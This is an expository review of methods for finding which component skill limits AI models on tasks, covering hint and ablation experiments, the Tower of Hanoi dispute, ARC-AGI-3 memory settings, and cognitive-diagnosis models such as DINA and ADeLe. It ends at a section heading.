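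One of the problems concerns an office lunch. Each tray of food costs $68 before a 14% discount, plus an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 in total, and the question is what eleven would have cost. The discounted food for six trays comes to $350.88, so the fees total $3, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would therefore cost $648.78, with $643.28 for food and $5.50 in fees.

When the researchers then stated the hidden amounts, such as the fee, in the problems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 93.1%, Llama 3.3 70B's from 82.2% to 95.1%, and Qwen2.5 72B's from 73.1% to 79.7%. GPT-4o could evidently read the problems and do the arithmetic nearly every time. If it did both equally well when the amount was hidden, it inferred the amount correctly in about 74% of the problems (0.686/0.931).

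In the ARC-style puzzles, the model received help with perception but still had to infer the rules itself. Here the help replaced part of the ability being tested, because these problems differ from ordinary calculation in requiring the model to infer a hidden fact. The gain is therefore evidence of a weakness in the target capability.

This definition also excludes the base-9 sums that Wu and colleagues called counterfactual. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that the instructions for those sums state the changed condition, so the model has nothing to infer.

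The researchers found even larger gains with short computer programs. On programs containing "while" loops, most models that do not reason at length before answering scored below 10% when a value was hidden and above 70% when it was given. But giving the value makes the answer easier to produce as well as removing the need for abduction. Several hidden values can be consistent with what a program did, and the model has to list every answer that could follow. Once the value is known, there is only one answer. The lunch problem is a cleaner comparison because only one fee is possible.

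The researchers looked for the cause in the models' written reasoning by having o4-mini grade planning and calculation separately. Larger Qwen models calculated better but did not consistently plan better. However, under the grading instructions, a model gets the lowest planning mark if it starts by trying every possible hidden value. This approach is slow but can be valid, so the planning grade partly measures whether the model used the researchers' preferred strategy.

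### Finding the right button

An early experiment with web agents used a person as the supplied component. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) presents SeeAct, an agent that looks at a web page and describes what to do next. It then has to match that description to a particular button or field, a skill called *grounding*. On three sets of tasks, SeeAct completed 40%, 32% and 37% of individual steps correctly when it chose from a list of the page's elements, and 62%, 65% and 62% when a person identified the element it had described. The comparison with human help used only 30 tasks from each set.

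Grounding was a serious weakness, but more than a third of the steps still failed when a person did the grounding. An agent that completes 62% of steps correctly would finish about 9% of five-step tasks if its errors were independent. The person may also have supplied more than grounding. Someone who reads "click the search button" on a page with two search buttons will naturally choose the one that makes sense for the task.

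For newer agents, planning looks like the more serious problem. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a security system in which one model plans and another reads the screen, and finds that the system's success depends mainly on the planner. *IntentCUA* (2026), which is closer to SeeAct's use of human help, gave a computer-use agent records of how people had carried out tasks, and success rose from 22.7% to about 46%. These records show both what to do and where to click, so the gain could come from better planning, better grounding or both. A modern version of the SeeAct experiment would need one condition in which a person only locates the buttons and another in which a person only decides the next step.

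### Leakage

The office-lunch experiment deliberately removed part of the target capability, but help can also remove part of it by accident. *Leakage* is help with an incidental subskill that also gives away part of what the target capability should produce. In the questions about Hitachi software, for example, one supplied conclusion names the command and the three values that the grader looks for, so a model can pass by copying them. This is fine for testing whether the model can compose an answer, but the result is not evidence of good reasoning.

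A simple check is to give the model the help without the rest of the problem. If it still answers correctly, the help contains the answer. If it doesn't, the help may still give too much away, because the help and the problem together can make a good guess possible even when neither would alone.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested whether models that answer factual questions wrongly sometimes have the right answer stored but fail to retrieve it, as happens to people when a name is on the tip of their tongue. They gave 16 models the first token (a word or part of a word) of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. They excluded single-token answers, since the first token would have been the whole answer.

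But the first token also carries information. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may well guess Paris after hearing that it begins with P. The models became less accurate when the answer started with a random token and, in tests on Llama 3.1, when it started with a plausible but wrong one. These controls show that the correct token matters, but not whether it helps the model recall the answer or just lets it guess.

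To separate the two, Sok and colleagues paired questions that call for the same type of answer. They tested each question with the first token of its correct answer and with the first token of its partner's answer. For the Olympics question, these might be the beginnings of "Paris" and "London". They matched the two tokens by the probability the model had assigned them beforehand, and used only questions for which the correct token was not among the model's top candidates. A model that was only guessing should continue both tokens with equal confidence. The four models they tested were more confident after the correct token for 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

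Llama 3.1 8B answered 15.3% of these questions correctly without help and 30.1% with the correct first token. When the researchers tried both the correct token and the wrong one, and kept the answer the model was more confident in, it got 25.3% right. Choosing between the two answers at random would give about 15%, because the wrong token almost never led to a right answer. So the model recognised many correct beginnings. But it failed to recognise many others, so the gain from 15.3% to 30.1% can't be read as the share of facts the model knew but couldn't recall.

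#### Hints of increasing strength

Leakage is often a matter of degree, so it is useful to measure how much help a model needs. An expert can prepare a series of increasingly strong hints and record the weakest one that leads to success. For an agent repairing a program, the first hint might be to read the error log, the second that the fault involves dates, and the third which line to change. Two agents that both fail without help may need hints of very different strength.

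Sok and colleagues similarly added one token of the correct answer at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all the longer beginnings combined. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends intermediate milestones in tests of dangerous capabilities for a related reason: a simple pass or fail can hide gradual improvement.

The size of a hint can also be roughly measured in bits. A hint that picks out one of eight equally plausible next steps supplies log₂ 8, or 3, bits. An agent that needs such a hint could instead try all eight steps, if it can tell when one has worked and a wrong attempt does no lasting damage. Needing a few bits of help is then only a weak barrier. Hints that explain a method are harder to measure this way because they don't select from a fixed list of alternatives.

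### Who gains from the help

Extra time and other accommodations in school tests carry the same risk of leakage. Researchers who study them often look for a *differential boost*, meaning that pupils with the relevant impairment should benefit more than others. If extra time raises slow readers' scores and hardly affects anyone else's, it has probably removed an obstacle. If everyone gains equally, it may have made the mathematics itself easier. A stricter rule requires that pupils without the impairment gain nothing.

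An evaluator can run the same test on several models and use separate component tests to find which ones have the weakness. In the ACRE experiment, Wang and colleagues could have given GPT-4o's descriptions to GPT-4o as well as to LLaVA-1.5. A model that already reads the pictures well should gain little from them. If it gained a lot, the descriptions would probably be helping with the reasoning too.

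Gains in percentage points are hard to compare when one model already scores near 100%. GPT-4o scored 93% on ACRE, so it could gain at most 7 points, while LLaVA-1.5 gained 48 when GPT-4o's descriptions replaced its own. LLaVA-1.5's rise from 34.5% to 82.5% is a gain of about 2.2 in log odds, and the same gain would take GPT-4o from 93% to 99%. An evaluator who compared 6 points with 48 might therefore wrongly conclude that the help had favoured the weaker model.

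Rakhsha and colleagues reduced this problem in two of their games by giving stronger models longer versions, so that every model succeeded about 30% of the time without help. When they then compared the gains, larger models tended to benefit more from an accurate account of the current state. An evaluator who gave every model the same short games might have missed this, because the larger models would have had little room to improve.

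## Lowering or removing a demand of the task

An evaluator can supply a component only if they have a correct version of it. They can also change how much the task demands of that component while keeping the target capability the same, which is called an *ablation*. To study planning, for example, they might keep the rules of a puzzle but vary the length of its solution, the format of the answer, how much the model has to remember between moves, or whether the model receives the board as a picture or as text.

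### What a change in the score shows

Suppose a model reads the board correctly 90% of the time and then finds a workable plan 20% of the time, so it solves 18% of the puzzles. Blurring the board until the model reads it correctly only 45% of the time would halve the score to 9%. Under the product model, halving the success rate at planning would have the same effect, even though planning is the weaker component. A fall in the score therefore shows that the task uses a component, but not that the component was the bottleneck. Perfecting each component separately would identify the bottleneck, because perfect reading would raise the score only to 20%, while perfect planning would raise it to 90%.

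A floor effect can also hide the damage from degrading a component. An evaluator needs about 40 puzzles in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30%, but about 2,300 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two leading models it examined in spring 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games without instructions. Taking away the models' notes could hardly have lowered these scores, however much the models relied on the notes. When scores are this low, the evaluator first has to make the task easy enough for the model to succeed some of the time.

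It is also hard to change one demand without changing others. A longer puzzle usually requires more moves, a longer answer and more memory, and this was one of the main problems in a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length without changing the rules or the method.

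In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and one wrong move failed the whole solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every puzzle with five disks and almost none with eight or more. Models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

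A steep fall in accuracy is not enough to support that conclusion, because even a small, constant error rate per move would cause it. The table shows how often a model would solve the puzzle if it had the same probability of getting each move right.

| Disks | Moves | Solved at 99% accuracy per move | Solved at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
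| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically never | 2% |

But the extra moves don't fully explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell as disks were added. At a constant error rate per move, a model that solves 97% of five-disk puzzles would solve about 77% of eight-disk ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved fewer than that, so its accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzles. It sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

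#### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues next added the standard recursive algorithm to the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same size as before. If the models had been failing because they could not find the algorithm, this should have helped. They may have already known such a famous algorithm and gained nothing from seeing it again, but in that case finding it was not the problem either. The weakness was probably in carrying out the steps.

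To check that this was not specific to a well-known puzzle, they repeated the test with Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. Supplying an algorithm did not help there either, but that algorithm was a search that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends. It doesn't specify the next move, so a model following it still has to find the solution. The Checker Jumping result is therefore much weaker evidence about whether a model can carry out a known plan.

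#### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the collapse on the experiment's design. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000. The models had a limit of 64,000, so they could not have passed with 13 disks however well they reasoned, which METR would call a spurious failure. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who can be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues counted the models as failing these versions.

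They accepted both points in a revised version of their paper and dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But these flaws don't explain the main result. Models' accuracy collapsed at around eight or nine disks, where the solution is still well below the output limit, and they mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

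Lawsen later revised the comment. The earlier version calculated that the models would reach their output limit at six or seven disks, assuming they rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. After readers pointed out that the models don't do this, Lawsen withdrew the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen now argues that the models choose to stop early. In someone else's replication, for example, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

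Some answers may have ended this way, but stopping early leaves an incomplete list, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A milder version of Lawsen's explanation fits better. When the solution is long, a model may stop working out each move carefully and write the list from a rough sense of the pattern. That would also explain why the models wrote less reasoning for harder puzzles. An evaluator could test this by asking for the solution in short blocks and requiring the model to work out the position of the disks before each block.

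Random variation is a less likely cause. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, which gives a long answer more chances to go wrong. When Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. With the randomness on, the model solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy did not collapse until nine.

#### Asking for a program

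Listing the 32,767 moves for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, so Lawsen instead asked for a short Lua program that would print them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 all did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials to estimate the success rate reliably.

This shows that the models could express the method, but the change of format removed more than the need for a long answer. The computer running the program keeps track of the disks and makes every move, so the model doesn't have to. The program is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could write it from memory, and the test can't distinguish devising a method from recalling one.

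Two other tests would separate these skills better. Asking for a program that solves the puzzle under a newly invented rule would test whether the model can devise a method. Showing it a position from the middle of a solution and asking for the next move would test whether it can apply the method when it doesn't have to remember earlier moves.

Whether the long list is an incidental demand depends on the claim. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know whether models can carry out a long series of logical steps without tools, and writing a program doesn't test that. They compare using tools to a student using software to answer an exam on integration. If the claim is that models cannot work out how to solve the puzzle, the long list is incidental, and the evidence from the Tower of Hanoi does not support the claim.

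The evidence from River Crossing is harder to dismiss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but often went wrong by the fourth move of the 11-move River Crossing solution. Solution length can't explain that. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. If so, the models may have recalled a method for the Tower of Hanoi but had to find one for River Crossing, which would make planning the bottleneck only in River Crossing.

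### Carrying out a plan

Sinha and colleagues proposed to settle the dispute by separating planning from execution. They argued that models that follow the right method for many moves before making a mistake know the plan but fail to carry it out correctly. They designed the running-total task to isolate execution. Each word the model receives determines what it must look up next, so it needs no plan, and the dictionary in the prompt contains the facts it needs. Any errors must therefore come from looking up numbers, adding them or keeping track of the total. Models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them.

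Their results show that execution alone can fail in a long task. They don't prove that execution errors caused the failure in the Tower of Hanoi, but because supplying the algorithm didn't help either, they make this the most likely explanation.

#### How step accuracy limits task length

A simple formula relates accuracy on a single step to the length of task a model can complete. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and can't correct a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps without an error is pᴴ. To find the length at which this chance equals some success rate s, set

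pᴴ = s

and take logarithms of both sides, which gives H ln p = ln s, and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, ln(s) is −0.693. A model that gets 99% of steps right can therefore complete a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete a task about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score by only 0.9 percentage points.

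#### Editing the model's history

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but in the running-total task it fell. Editing the record showed that it fell both because the history grew longer and because the history contained the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that model size affected these two causes differently. When the record was correct, the largest models that answered without reasoning first, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100. Length alone no longer lowered their accuracy much, but errors in the record still did. An evaluator who varied only the number of turns could not have told these effects apart.

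The Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer avoided this problem, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. For models that answered directly, removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced the problem. Asking them to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

This finding may not apply to the Tower of Hanoi, where reasoning models did fail. In the running-total task, the model starts its reasoning over on every turn. In the Tower of Hanoi, it writes several hundred moves in a single answer, so an early mistake stays in its context while it writes the rest.

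#### Step counts in 2025

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could carry out in one answer. They increased the number of words they gave it at once to find the largest number at which its total was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than about six words. The table gives the results for four reasoning models and the accuracy per step that the formula implies for an 80% success rate.

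| Model | Steps in one answer | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 could carry out 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but at these rates either model would probably make no mistakes in a test of 100 separate steps. A component test that short would miss a weakness that determines whether the model can finish a long task.

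All four models date from 2025, so the counts are a poor guide to what current models can do. The counts also don't carry over directly to other tasks. A model can add numbers in any order and combine subtotals, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position after the previous move.

### Why one planner beats another

Ablation can also help explain why one model outscores another. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can divide a large job among many agents. In an ordinary test, a good plan can fail because an agent does its part badly. *OrchBench* removed the need for agents to perform well by replacing them with a simulator, which calculates the quality of the result from the plan alone.

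The planner receives a graph of how the subtasks depend on one another. It assigns each subtask to an agent and decides which results the agents pass to one another. Each agent has limited memory, so the planner also decides how much to compress those results. The final quality falls if an agent doesn't receive a result it needs or if compression loses important details.

Ren and colleagues compared a strong planner, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a weak one, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini. They reran the plans in the simulator with some demands removed.

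| Version of the test | Quality with Gemini's plans | Quality with Doubao's plans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 0.690 | 0.443 | 0.247 |
| No penalty for missing transfers | 0.698 | 0.686 | 0.011 |
| Simulator fills in missing transfers | 0.697 | 0.663 | 0.035 |
| Simulator fills in transfers, and compression loses nothing | 0.933 | 0.933 | about 0 |

Filling in the missing transfers closed about 86% of the gap between the two models' plans. On jobs with 100 subtasks, Doubao's plans left out an average of 22.7 necessary transfers, compared with 0.07 for Gemini's. Making compression harmless then raised the quality of both models' plans by a similar amount. Information lost through compression therefore lowers the quality of both models' plans, but the missing transfers explain most of the difference between them.

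Quality in the simulator depends almost entirely on transfers and compression, so when neither can do any harm, plans can differ little in quality. The last row therefore doesn't show that Doubao otherwise plans as well as Gemini. Ren and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the benchmark needs these two demands to distinguish strong planners from weak ones.

In a separate experiment, Ren and colleagues tested whether repairing a transfer helps in practice. For 20 tasks, they added one transfer to an existing plan where the simulator predicted an improvement, then had real agents carry out both versions. The average score rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5. Adding a randomly chosen transfer as a control would have shown whether the agents needed that particular information or did better with more information of any kind.

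The simulator is only a rough guide to real performance. Across six models, its scores correlated with the quality of real runs at 0.82, but the correlation fell to 0.42 when the researchers left out one model.

### Input format in ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, a player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to discover what the controls do, what the objects are for and how to win. If people typically need *h* actions to complete a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, capped at 1.15. A model that uses twice as many actions as people scores 0.25.

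*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) varied the format in which a model received a game. On the first level of one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the grid as 4,096 numbers and used up 200 to 300 actions without finishing. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when it received a picture, in 12 when the picture came with a description of the layout, and in 6 when it could also write Python. People need about 10 actions.

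These were single trials, all run on the same level on 12 October 2026. The difference between 12 actions and 6 could easily be due to chance. The failure with numbers is more striking, but one run can't show how often it would happen.

The result is also the reverse of what Beger and colleagues found on ConceptARC, where o3 did far better with numbers than with pictures. The reason may be that the ARC-AGI-3 grids are much larger, or that newer models read pictures better. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that one format is easier for every model and task.

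Banwait concludes that perception, rather than planning, is the main bottleneck. Part of the evidence is that the model failed a harder level from screenshots alone, but completed it in six actions after a briefing on what the objects were for and how the game worked. Working these out is a large part of what ARC-AGI-3 tests, so the briefing supplied part of the target capability. The result suggests that the model could plan once it understood the game, but it might have failed earlier because it misread the screen or because it couldn't work out the rules.

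A comparison across all 25 public games found a much smaller effect. Banwait built an agent around Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, and wrote a program to describe the objects on the screen and suggest what they might be for. The agent scored 59.4% without these descriptions and 63.5% with them. Each score comes from a single run, and other settings may have differed, so the gain of four points is uncertain. In both runs the agent could also write code to analyse the grid, which may have supplied much of what the descriptions would have added.

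### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

The evidence that memory has held models back is stronger. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% under the official conditions, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes much of the model's apparent confusion to the loss of that reasoning. OpenAI tripled the score by keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of cutting it off.

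ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* made a similar comparison in September 2026. With only its own notes, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort it used. When the software kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations, the model scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting and 99.9% at best. The change added about 80 points at low effort and about 36 at maximum effort.

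The model could evidently explore the games, work out their rules and plan. There is little risk of leakage, because the software preserved only what the model had worked out for itself. However, both this comparison and OpenAI's changed two features at once, so they don't show how much each feature contributed.

Extra effort made almost no difference once the software preserved the model's reasoning. In the standard set-up, however, the score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, so an evaluator who used only that version might have wrongly concluded that the bottleneck was too little reasoning effort.

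ARC Prize still considers the standard set-up a fair test because it thinks a truly general intelligence should be able to decide what to write down. The set-up also gives every company's model the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant to a claim about what GPT-6 Astra can do in actual use, because users can have the software keep the model's reasoning.

#### Current scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly 100% during 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports an intermediate score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 achieved its score with a non-standard test set-up, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The winner of a separate competition for systems that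 run offline scored 72.56%.

Some smaller models still score close to zero, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. To learn more about their weaknesses, an evaluator would have to lower a demand of the games. Learning more about the leading models' weaknesses would require raising a demand instead, for example by limiting how much those models can remember.

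## Estimating component abilities from many tasks

Supplying a component or lowering a demand requires a new version of the task and new runs for every suspected weakness. When there are many possible weaknesses, an evaluator can instead use existing tasks that differ in their demands. The evaluator labels each task by how much of each component it demands, then infers the model's level on each component from its pattern of passes and failures. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that fails to fetch a reward hidden behind a wall. The agent may not understand that hidden objects still exist, may forget where the reward was, or may be unable to get there. If it does well on other tasks that require memory and complex navigation, the first explanation becomes the most likely.

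### The DINA model

Educational testers have formal models for this kind of inference. The simplest for tasks that need several skills at once is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". It treats each skill as something a test-taker either has or lacks. A table called the *Q-matrix* has a row for each task and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the task requires the skill and a 0 where it doesn't. Each task j also has a *slip* probability sⱼ, the chance of failing despite having every required skill, and a *guess* probability gⱼ, the chance of passing without them all:

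P(pass task j) = (1 − sⱼ)^ξ × gⱼ^(1 − ξ)

Here ξ is 1 if the test-taker has every skill the task requires and 0 otherwise, so the probability is 1 − sⱼ when ξ is 1 and gⱼ when ξ is 0. Unlike the product model, DINA gives a test-taker who lacks two required skills the same probability as one who lacks only one.

Suppose a model attempts four tasks, each with a slip probability of 10% and a guess probability of 20%.

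| Task | Requires reading pictures | Requires inferring rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a picture | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| Find the rule in a table of numbers | 0 | 1 | Pass |
| First picture puzzle | 1 | 1 | Fail |
| Second picture puzzle | 1 | 1 | Fail |

A model that can infer rules but not read pictures would produce these results with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 46%. The evaluator does the same calculation for the other three combinations of skills. If all four combinations were equally likely beforehand, dividing each of the four likelihoods by their sum gives the probability of that combination given the results.

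| Skills the model has | Probability of these results | Probability that this is the right description |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Inferring rules only | 46.1% | 80% |
| Reading pictures only | 1.3% | 2% |
| Neither | 10.2% | 18% |

The model most likely can't read the pictures. The 18% reflects the chance that it guessed the rule in the table, and passing a second task of that kind would cut this to about 5%. With the two picture puzzles alone, we would have known only that something was missing, and the last three rows would each have had a probability of 33%.

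Researchers have begun to apply such models to AI. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses DINA because multi-step mathematics problems often require several skills together, and *From Scores to Skills* (2025) uses a Q-matrix written by experts for finance questions. But treating skills as all or nothing is crude for language models, because DINA cannot distinguish 99% accuracy per step from 99.9%, a difference that matters a great deal in long tasks.

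### Measurement layouts

Burden and colleagues measure each skill as a level instead of marking it present or absent. Their *measurement layout* is a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. Some variables are known features of each task, such as how far away a reward is. Others are unknown properties of the agent: its abilities, its biases (such as a preference for turning left) and how erratically it behaves. The researchers write a formula for each arrow, then use a standard sampling algorithm to find the values of these properties that best explain the results.

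In the usual formula, the chance that a component works depends on the margin between the agent's ability and the task's demand. A logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns this margin into a probability. If the task needs both of two components, the layout multiplies their probabilities:

P(success) = σ(ability₁ − demand₁) × σ(ability₂ − demand₂)

An agent whose navigation exceeds the demand by 2 and whose vision falls short by 1 would succeed with probability 0.88 × 0.27, or about 24%. The full version also allows for biases and noise. If one component can make up for another, the layout adds them instead of multiplying.

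Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 agents that had entered the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. They had only 69 tasks from which to estimate each agent's navigation and vision, so the estimates were rough. For one agent that passed 54% of the tasks, the navigation estimate was 2.50 on a scale of 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08.

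Nobody knew these agents' true abilities, so the researchers ran a second test on simulated agents. One team invented 30 agents with specified strengths and weaknesses and generated their results on tasks about hidden objects. A second team used a layout to infer the strengths and weaknesses without being told them, and described about 75% of the agents correctly. The second team did particularly well on agents that understood hidden objects but had one specific weakness, which is the case that matters most for finding a bottleneck. It failed to detect the "fraudsters", which imitated understanding with a trick such as going to the place where the reward was last visible.

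The numerical estimates were less accurate. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for four of the seven abilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Ability | All 30 agents | 13 agents built only from features in the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding hidden objects | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Climbing ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |

For comparison, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.29 if the true abilities were spread evenly over the scale, and a larger error if most were near the ends.

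The second team's layout had no variable for the type of task, and this omission affected its results for one agent. The agent understood hidden objects reliably only when they were under cups, and the cup tasks were also the only hidden-object tasks without platforms. The layout therefore indicated that the agent did not understand hidden objects and had trouble with platforms.

### ADeLe's demand scales

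An expert has to design a measurement layout for each set of tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a general set of labels for rating any written task on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, attention, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. The standard false-belief test, for example, might be rated 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

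Two of the 18 scales measure demands that are often incidental. *Atypicality* measures how unlikely the task, or one like it, is to have appeared in books or online. This matters because a model may remember a familiar task. *Volume* rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten simple sums marked as a single question have a higher volume than one sum, but require no better arithmetic. A separate nineteenth rating measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

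GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions of each level with three examples. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings they agreed on.

#### Reading an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on one scale by plotting its success rate against the level of demand and fitting a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. They include a question only if none of its other demands is rated higher than the one they are measuring. For Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of the natural sciences, this left about 3,800 questions. The model got 62% of them right, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions many times would lower the score to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each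 level would stay the same.

To explain a failure, the evaluator compares the model's profile with the task's. For example, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales will probably fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is too low. Its other abilities are sufficient, so improving them should make little difference.

In the profiles of 15 models, none newer than early 2025, knowledge depended mainly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic, quantities and understanding other minds, although the last result rests on only about 300 questions. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary released when the work was published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the benchmarks' demands differ so much.

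The scales also show that benchmarks rarely measure only what their names suggest. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those they measure in practice. For nine of them, the two lists had nothing in common. A logic benchmark can require logic and still fail to measure it if its questions cover too narrow a range of difficulty to show how good a model is.

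The ADeLe Team prefers scales defined in advance to *factor analysis*, which derives abilities from how scores vary across many models. Factor analysis misses an ability that every model in the sample has, or that none has, because such an ability causes no variation in scores. Factor analyses of language models have variously found one, two or three underlying abilities.

The strongest models' profiles are the least certain, because the collection has few questions above level 5. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly and still did fairly well at the top level. Any ability estimate above 5 is therefore an extrapolation. It depends partly on an artificial point of zero success at level 20, which the researchers added to every curve. The problem is presumably worse for current models.

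#### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings by training a simple statistical model for each language model to predict which questions it would get right. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a question the language model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. They compared these predictions with those of a fine-tuned language model that read the questions and a method that used numerical representations of the words.

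| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings' advantage was largest on new benchmarks, where an evaluator most needs a prediction. But the predictions' AUROC also fell there, most of all for the reasoning models. For o1 it dropped from 0.85 on new questions from familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it dropped only from 0.88 to 0.83. Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is for familiar tasks and is not the share of predictions that were right.

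### Skill slices

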